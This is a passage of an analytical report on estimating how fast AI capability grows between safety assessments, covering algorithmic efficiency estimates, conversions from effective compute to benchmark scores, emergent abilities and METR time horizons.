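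The preferred version of the model gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of roughly 2x to 6x, so a figure that governments may well consult today is still based on work from the early days of large language models.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula, and when they pooled the ten that predicted best, the 95% interval for the doubling time widened to 1.5–17.6 months. Beside the original estimate, Epoch AI lists a later recalculation with updated data, which gives a yearly gain of 3x with an interval of 1.5x to 64x.

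Ho and colleagues also warn that their method can't give reliable rates over short periods, which an allowance depends on. Progress may come in large jumps. They estimate that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was equivalent to a 7.2x increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3x to 46x. At the average rate of progress, the field would take nearly two years to gain that much, and developers can't schedule such an advance the way they schedule a training run.

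### Compute and methods rising together

The newer models in such a dataset generally used both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell which of the two lowered the error. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the problem is worse if companies choose how much compute or data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

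If a company with unusually good methods also scales up, both the methods and the scale improve its model's performance. A statistical fit that doesn't account for the quality of the methods attributes their contribution to scale, so it overestimates the effect of scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. The opposite bias can occur if a company with good methods doesn't scale up because it is already ahead.

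Whitfill doesn't know which effect is stronger, but one clue is the exponent β in the formula, which measures how much extra data reduces the error. Controlled experiments that keep the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper's estimate was about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn 3x a year into about 1.1x.

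That is an extreme correction, and Whitfill calls it a first pass. The experiments and the historical data differ in other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset. In simulations where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the estimate ranged from 16.5%, when compute choices and hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5, to 93%, when the correlation was −0.5. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, so researchers need experiments in which they control the methods and the compute themselves.

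### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that removed improvements, such as better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Multiplying the individual gains, including the change from older designs to the Transformer, predicted a total gain of 21.7x, but the measured total was only 7.9x because the improvements partly overlapped. A developer that estimates its own progress by multiplying the gains from separate experiments may therefore overestimate it.

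These totals are far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper's rate implies over about a decade. The experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from scale. When the researchers compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grew as the models got larger. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models gave a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which have benefits that depend on scale, accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

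The conclusion extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 operations to models trained with about 10^22, so a small error in how fast the gap widens would change the total a great deal. The experiments also left out post-training and relied on other people's results for some newer designs.

But if the finding is even roughly right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is the growing benefit of old inventions as compute increases. A series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type gains 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. A developer setting an allowance should therefore measure gains against the methods used for the last model it tested, because gains measured against the methods of 2012 or 2020 may include benefits that the tested model already had.

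It also means that compute and efficiency aren't really separate inputs. A developer that trains a much larger model may also get an unusually large efficiency gain, and one that stops scaling may find that its efficiency gains shrink. Small experiments may not reveal this in advance and can mislead in either direction. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, said many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

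### Why recent estimates disagree

Better training data can account for much of the progress that people call algorithmic. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment that combined public model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale, 10^19 operations, better data gave the same gain over the period as 12.0x the compute, and better model recipes the same gain as 3.7x. Together they gave 1.57x a year (error range 1.49x to 1.65x), or about 15x over six years, well short of the 44x obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

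This is the lowest of the recent estimates, and there are several reasons to think it is too low for frontier models. The models were very small, so the experiment would have missed gains that appear only at scale. The test combined ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, whereas a test of coding problems might have rewarded quite different data. The experiment also left out synthetic data, material written by human experts and all post-training. However, careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones, which would make the estimate too high in that respect.

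Other measures of performance give higher rates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5x a year from the length of task that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues got about 6x from their combined index of benchmarks. These figures are hard to compare with one based on predicting Wikipedia text, because a change in training can improve performance a lot on one measure and hardly at all on another. Developers also tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

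Post-training may explain more of the gap. Epoch AI found that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from 10 times more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The 2024 paper deliberately excluded such gains, and there is too little public data on post-training compute to fit a trend.

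In February 2026 Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 paper, estimated the combined efficiency gain from pre-training and post-training in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho's best guess was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, based on evidence Ho called "pretty shoddy". Ho also gave a reason to doubt such a high rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later model would be about a million times more efficient, although their designs are not all that different. Better data and scale-dependent gains could explain some of that, but Ho wasn't sure they could explain all of it.

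The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper tracked the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each of several scores on a benchmark index. That amount fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x a year.

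The individual results ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x a year, and each came from no more than eight models. A critic on LessWrong, the forum where the full post appeared, argued that a method with such a spread is unreliable. The post's author agreed that the precise numbers were untrustworthy but replied that most were still well above 3x. Excluding two large models that the critic suspected of driving the result left the median at 16x. The author's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

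MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has reached it. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know the capability is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The developer with the best model has no stronger model to copy. Its allowance for progress between assessments depends on how far better methods extend the best available capability, and a rate of 16x or 60x probably overstates that.

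Several well-known estimates of algorithmic progress are around 3x or 4x a year, including a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence. Some of the estimates cover the resources needed to train a model and one covers the resources needed to run it, so they don't confirm each other. A developer can use 3x as a central case for pre-training, but should also calculate the allowance at higher rates.

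### From yearly growth to months

Let c be the yearly growth factor of training compute and a the yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency. Over t years, effective compute grows by

(c × a)^t

At 5x for compute and 3x for efficiency, effective compute grows 15x a year. Six months is half a year, so growth is the square root of 15, or 3.9x. To find how long a given factor G takes, turn the formula round:

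t = ln G ÷ ln(c × a)

For a 4x rise, this gives 1.386 ÷ 2.708 = 0.51 years, or just over six months. A 6x rise takes about eight months. If efficiency instead grows 6x a year, effective compute grows 30x a year, or 5.5x in six months. A 4x rise then takes under five months, and a 6x rise takes a little over six months.

By the same formula, the 1.5x slack that Anthropic's original policy left for testing would last 7.8 weeks at growth of 15x a year and 6.2 weeks at 30x. In the middle of a training run it could last much less time, such as the one month in the earlier example.

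The table repeats the calculation for several estimates of efficiency, with compute growth held at 5x a year.

| Efficiency gain a year | Basis | Growth in 6 months | Time to 4x | Time to 6x | 1.5x slack lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | Dwarkesh Podcast, small experiments | 2.8x | 8.1 months | 10.4 months | 10 weeks |
| 2.1x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated experiments | 3.2x | 7.1 months | 9.1 months | 9.0 weeks |
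| 3x | Ho and colleagues (2024), rounded | 3.9x | 6.1 months | 7.9 months | 7.8 weeks |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues (2025), benchmark index | 5.5x | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 6.2 weeks |
| 10x | Ho's 2026 guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, with post-training | 7.1x | 4.3 months | 5.5 months | 5.4 weeks |
| 20x | MIRI, catch-up progress | 10x | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 4.6 weeks |

A developer that believed the 3x estimate would consider a six-month interval and a 4x interval nearly equivalent. If the true figure were 10x, growth over six months would probably exceed even a 6x buffer.

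The uncertainty within each estimate matters as much as the choice between them. The 2024 paper's original interval for efficiency, 1.8x to 6.3x a year, gives six-month growth of 3.0x to 5.6x. Ho's 80% interval of 2x to 50x gives 3.2x to 15.8x. Uncertainty about compute growth has much less effect. With efficiency fixed at 3x a year, raising compute growth from 4x to 6x a year changes the six-month figure only from 3.5x to 4.2x. If the errors in the efficiency and compute estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, including the uncertainty about compute shifts the ends of Ho's six-month range by less than 1%.

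Growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency may not be independent, since there is evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale. If large increases in compute tend to bring large gains in efficiency, high values of the two will occur together, and the range of their combined growth will be wider than if they were independent. A developer about to start an unusually large training run should therefore be wary of combining its planned compute with an average rate of efficiency improvement.

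Testing more often is the simplest way to reduce the effect of this uncertainty. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains that differ 25-fold (2x or 50x) lead to only a fivefold difference in estimated growth over six months. Over three months the difference is a little over twofold, with growth of 1.8x at the low end and just under 4x at the high end. However, this works only for smooth growth. A developer with a large new model due in month two has to allow for the whole jump, however often it tests.

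## Converting effective compute into capability scores

Until 2026, Anthropic used a fourfold rise in effective compute as a trigger for testing. Effective compute measures what went into a model, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack. To find out how much closer a fourfold rise brings a model to the threshold, a developer has to convert effective compute into general capability, and then convert that into a score on the dangerous task. General capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. The score on any one task follows an S-shaped curve, so the same fourfold rise may add almost nothing to it or about 30 percentage points.

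### The Rosetta Stone formulas

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues provide a formula for each conversion. The formula for benchmark scores is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the capability of the AI model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the score changes around that point. A benchmark whose tasks are similarly hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them can probably do most of the others.

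Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so the researchers estimated them together from 1,324 benchmark scores. They chose the values that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They used only models with results on at least four benchmarks, because two benchmarks can only be compared through models tested on both. Stretching or shifting the scale would leave the predictions unchanged, so they set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

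The fit uses no release dates or compute figures. The researchers brought in compute afterwards, with a second formula:

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, and k is the capability gained each time compute grows 2.7-fold (a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm). The software term b covers whatever makes one model better than another trained with the same compute, mainly better algorithms and data.

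Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. The estimate uses three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168. Subtracting k × ln F from each frontier model's capability gives its b, which rose by 0.297 units a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. This is the 6x yearly efficiency gain, which ranges from 1x to 50x across the three families.

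The two terms combine into one. If G is the growth in effective compute, then

gain in capability = k × ln G

### What 4x is worth

The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so a 4x rise in effective compute adds 0.168 × 1.386 = 0.23 units of capability. This is a little over a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also related their scale to the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. That conversion fits the data fairly well, and it implies that a model 0.23 units more capable can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long.

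Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so 0.23 units is about five months of progress. The rise may have accelerated in April 2024 to 0.689 units a year, and at that rate 0.23 units is four months of progress.

| Growth in effective compute | Gain if k = 0.12 | Gain if k = 0.168 | Gain if k = 0.20 | Months of frontier trend (k = 0.168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
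| 2x | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| 4x | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 5.1 |
| 6x | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 6.6 |
| 10x | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 8.4 |

The uncertainty in k matters less if a developer takes k and the efficiency gain from the same fit. Using LLaMA 2 gives a high k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4x a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives a low k of 0.12 and a gain of about 20x. If training compute grows 5x a year, the first pair implies a rise of 0.60 units a year and the second implies 0.55. These results are close because the researchers attribute to software any capability gain that compute doesn't explain.

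Mixing the pairs breaks this agreement. A k of 0.20 with a 20x efficiency gain implies 0.92 units a year, and a k of 0.12 with a 4x gain implies 0.36. An easier mistake to make is combining the average k with the 3x efficiency gain from the earlier study of errors in predicting text. That gives 0.168 × ln(5 × 3) = 0.45 units a year, about a sixth less than the measured trend, so an allowance based on it would be too small.

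The value of k matters most when a developer departs from the trend. If the next training run uses eight times as much compute with the same methods, the gain is 0.25 units at the lowest k and 0.42 at the highest. Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for choosing between these values, and the researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure. When they used every model with a compute estimate, they got a k of 0.22, which they think is too high because compute and methods improved together. A developer could measure its own k by training smaller models of different sizes with its current methods.

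If efficiency gains grow with scale, as some experiments suggest, new methods would also raise k. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

### From capability to a task score

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the capability scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit of the original scale equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the comparison. A 4x rise in effective compute therefore adds about 6 ECI points, and six months of progress at the frontier trend adds about 7.

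How much a gain of 7 ECI points raises a score depends on the benchmark's slope and the model's starting score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The table applies those slopes to two hypothetical dangerous-capability tests on which a model now scores 2%.

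| Capability gained (ECI points) | Score with slope 0.21 | Rise since last row | Score with slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | | 2% |
| 7 | 8% | 6 | 3% |
| 14 | 28% | 20 | 6% |
| 21 | 63% | 35 | 10% |
| 28 | 88% | 25 | 16% |
| 35 | 97% | 9 | 25% |

Each row adds the same amount of capability. On the steep test, a developer that saw the score rise from 2% to 8% and drew a straight line would expect 14% at the next assessment but get 28%, then 63% at the one after that.

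The developer can avoid this error by doing the sum in capability points. If the model scores p and the threshold is a score of q, solving the S-curve for capability gives

headroom = [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] ÷ α

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the allowance is 7 points. On the steep test, a model that scores 10% has 10.5 points of headroom and passes. A model that scores 20% is 30 percentage points below the threshold but has only 6.6 points of headroom, so it fails. On the shallow test, a score of 20% leaves 17.3 points of headroom, which is more than a year of growth at the trend rate. The developer therefore needs to know the slope of its own test, which it can estimate only from models whose scores are spread along the curve.

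A score of exactly zero is especially hard to use, since the formula would give infinite headroom. If a model fails all 40 tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). On the steep test, another 7 points of capability would raise a 7% success rate to 25%, but would raise a 0.5% rate only to 2%. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes how questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of capability precisely, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range with more noise. A developer that includes some easier versions of the dangerous task will get a signal earlier, but must run more tasks.

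New and difficult benchmarks have the same problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because most models were still on the flat lower part of the curve. In their data, scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, clustered near the bottom. Overestimating the difficulty of a hacking test makes the headroom look larger than it is.

Even the shape of the curve is uncertain at low scores. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-curve. This matters to a developer because if the S-curve is right, a rise from 1% to 3% gives some warning, but if the cut-off line is right, the score stays at zero until the model is capable enough to start succeeding.

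A single capability score also does not capture specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than expected from its overall capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models can have a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own domain. If a developer starts training heavily on biology or hacking, its models could gain more on a dangerous-capability test than the general trend implies.

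### How well scale predicts task scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides the best evidence that this sort of conversion can work. The researchers collected benchmark results for 77 publicly available models from 21 families and found that three underlying dimensions explained about 97% of the variation in scores. The main dimension, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Within each family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

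The researchers then used an S-curve to predict performance on harder tasks from these dimensions. They fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, abilities that others had described as appearing suddenly with scale. The predictions were accurate even when the models used for fitting did only slightly better than chance, and they held up for models released after the researchers had published them. In a separate test, GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents (models that take many actions in a row) were close to those predicted from weaker models.

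Predictions from raw training compute were much worse, because the same amount of compute produces different levels of ability in different model families. When setting an allowance for capability growth between assessments, this is a reason to convert compute to a measured capability scale first and then to a task score, rather than predict the task score directly from compute. The method requires some models that have begun to succeed at the task or a closely related one.

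Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and got much less encouraging results. Scores improved predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%) as the model's error in predicting text fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

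Small changes to the set-up could also change the pattern. Two groups of researchers trained models on the same text, but on a common-sense test one group got a clean trend and the other got a score that rose and fell. Their set-ups differed in details such as the model design and the number of answer choices.

Some of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from their methods. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation, so they classed a steep S-curve as irregular. Ruan and colleagues fitted S-curves, but on far fewer tasks and with other benchmark scores as the predictor. Even an S-curve can't explain scores that fall with scale or show no trend, so a developer shouldn't assume that scores on its own test will follow a predictable curve until it has plotted results from several models.

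More recent work has improved the predictions, but they remain uncertain. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. This is closer to what an allowance needs than an average score. They fitted an S-curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, mostly three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%.

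On difficult mathematics problems, however, the best attainable score kept rising over time for the same amount of compute, so a developer that estimated scores from compute alone would have underestimated the newer models. Dangerous tasks that need long chains of reasoning may follow the mathematics pattern more closely than that of the knowledge tests, where the curve was stable. The checks between periods also covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, but a developer setting an allowance usually has to predict the score of a model larger than any it has tested.

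*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones and from its errors on individual pieces of text. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve. Errors of this size are tolerable in the middle of the range but not near zero. On the steep test above, a 3.56-point error that turns a score of 2% into 5.56% is equivalent to about 5 ECI points, nearly as much as a 4x rise in effective compute adds.

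Predictions are more reliable when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites evidence that models trained on the same data with equal error in predicting text have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size and design. This can help a developer predict the capabilities of a later checkpoint of the model it tested. It helps less with a successor, because training data is one of the main things developers improve between generations.

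### Whether capabilities jump

The S-curve is steep in the middle but still smooth, and some researchers think certain capabilities appear more abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous capabilities emerge in this sense, a developer can't use past scores to set an allowance.

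Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers keep score. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the score counts only answers that are right in full, and the errors are independent, then

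score = p^L

With ten tokens, steady improvement in p produces what looks like a sudden ability:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The researchers tested this on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the sudden jump became a smooth rise. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models, which had seemed to score zero on a short test, beat chance. In a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

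The main evidence for real jumps comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared each model's scores on 12 tests with its error in predicting text. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, difficult exams and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the error fell to about 2.2, and then the scores began to rise. For the two exams, the flat stretch remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

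Scores stayed flat and then climbed gradually rather than jumping. This is still a serious problem for forecasting, because nothing in the flat stretch indicates when the climb will start.

Better scoring may not be enough to make benchmark results predictable from compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the earlier "mirage" paper, traced how a multiple-choice score is calculated from a model's probabilities. On one science test, the raw probability of the correct answer rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was compared with the probabilities of the wrong answers on offer, the share fell to about 40%. A model can become more confident in both the right answer and one particular wrong answer, which makes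 its choice hard to predict. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had removed some jumps in the earlier paper, didn't restore the link with compute.

Both explanations now have good support, for different cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups. Such an ability can seem to emerge gradually when results are averaged over many runs, but a developer trains its largest model only once and will get one outcome or the other.

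### Setting a threshold on an all-or-nothing score

A jump in an all-or-nothing score matters to a developer even if it is an artefact of the metric, because a threshold set on that score will be crossed just as suddenly. There is often a good reason to score a dangerous task this way. Someone who correctly completes nine of the ten steps in making a pathogen may have nothing that works, so the harm itself can depend on getting every step right.

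The artefact explanation gives the developer a way to forecast the jump. Suppose a model completes each step of a ten-step task 80% of the time, and the threshold is 30% success on the whole task. The model completes the whole task 11% of the time, well below the threshold. A 30% success rate on the whole task corresponds to 0.3^(1/10), or about 89%, on each step. The developer can apply the pass rule to the per-step rate, so that the model passes only if 80% plus the expected gain per step is less than 89%. A gain of 10 points per step would raise the whole-task score to 35%, above the threshold.

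This method requires testers to grade individual steps, and its assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is only approximately true. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will succeed more often than the formula predicts, so the developer should check the prediction against any whole-task results it has.

If the change is real, like the kind Du and colleagues found, grading the steps may not help, because scores on the steps could also stay at chance until the turning point. Testing more often would protect better than a larger allowance based on the flat stretch. Scores on Du and colleagues' tests climbed gradually once they started rising, so a developer that tests often has a chance to notice the first rise above chance and shorten its assessment interval before the model reaches the threshold.

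## Measuring growth from benchmark indices and time horizons

A developer can avoid most of these conversions by extending the trend in the scores directly. This works only if a given score means the same thing over time, and if the dangerous capability rises about as fast as whatever the scale measures. The two main public series are the ECI and METR's time horizon.

### What an ECI score means

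The ECI can cover several years of progress because, as Ho and colleagues explain, it combines easy benchmarks, which tell old models apart, with hard ones, which tell new models apart. Every score except the two that fix the scale has a 90% confidence interval. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), too close to show which is more capable. This uncertainty about a model's current position makes its headroom uncertain by about 3 points, nearly half of a six-month growth allowance, and a developer has to cover that in the rest of its buffer.

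Because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new data can change old scores. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with models up to December 2025, put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 had risen to 153.3, reversing their order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points, equivalent to two months of frontier progress. The earlier analysis also included models from before 2023, but Epoch found that this hardly affected the rankings. A developer that subtracts last year's published score from this year's will mix growth with revisions to the index, so it should take both scores from the same version and recalculate its threshold at the same time.

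The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. The step from 160 to 170 need not be as large as the step from 130 to 140. An allowance can still work without equal units if the threshold is on the same scale and scores rise by a fairly steady number of points per year. But a developer can't assume that a 7-point rise always brings the same increase in danger.

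### The slope before and after autumn 2026

Epoch fits a straight line to the models that set a record when they came out. The slope is 6 points a year for ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), and 14 points a year for thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Epoch's earlier analysis treated the frontier as one series with a bend in April 2024, and gave a slope of 15 points a year after the bend, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

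The next record scores were above the trend line. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch reported a few days later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The trend line reaches 168 by then, so Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points, or five months, ahead. Its score was at the top of Epoch's 90% prediction interval for that week (164 to 174).

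The new record modestly changes a line fitted to two years of data but greatly changes a rate calculated from the last year alone. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they add the November score to Epoch's September data, which mixes two versions of the index.

| Models | Period | Points a year | Gain in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning records | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 3 |
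| Reasoning records | September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 7 |
| Reasoning records plus Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2024 to November 2026 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2 only | October 2025 to November 2026 | 22 | 11 |

The 22 probably overstates the underlying rate, since GPT-5 Pro was 2 points below the line and Claude Fable 5.2 was 6 above it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data, also found evidence of a speed-up. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. The best ECI score rose about 15 points a year over that earlier period, so doubling the rate gives 30 points a year, or 15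 in six months. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

That wide interval shows how slowly a change in slope can become clear. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a sudden doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. METR, using real data a year after October 2025, still couldn't rule out a speed-up as small as 1.3x. Real accelerations may be gradual, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles those less well. A developer setting an allowance in December 2026 should treat 14 points a year as the low end of its range and 16 as a cautious central figure, and should check whether its verdicts change at 22 and 30.

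### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed scoring a model by the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. This unit is easier to interpret than an index point.

The version that METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a scoring program that marks the result as a success or a failure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, a simple relative of the item-response models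 behind the ECI:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 6 and β is 0.8, the 50% horizon is 2^7.5 minutes, or about three hours, and the 80% horizon is 54 minutes.

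A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A model may therefore be fully reliable at a particular dangerous task well before its horizon reaches that task's length.

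### How fast the horizon doubles

The horizons of record-setting models fall close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, and the line's slope gives a doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to the new tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about 20%, from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161). For models since 2024 it was 89 days. The 20% drop came entirely from the change in tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, which lowered the horizons of old models (one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%) and raised those of recent ones (GPT-5 rose by 55%).

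Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's later fit gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12 after METR corrected an error in its fitting method.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow for their profession, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A developer's estimate of the allowance is therefore fairly reliable, but its estimate of the headroom is not. The reanalysis could not test whether the harder tasks had stronger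 testers, a bias that could still change the doubling time.

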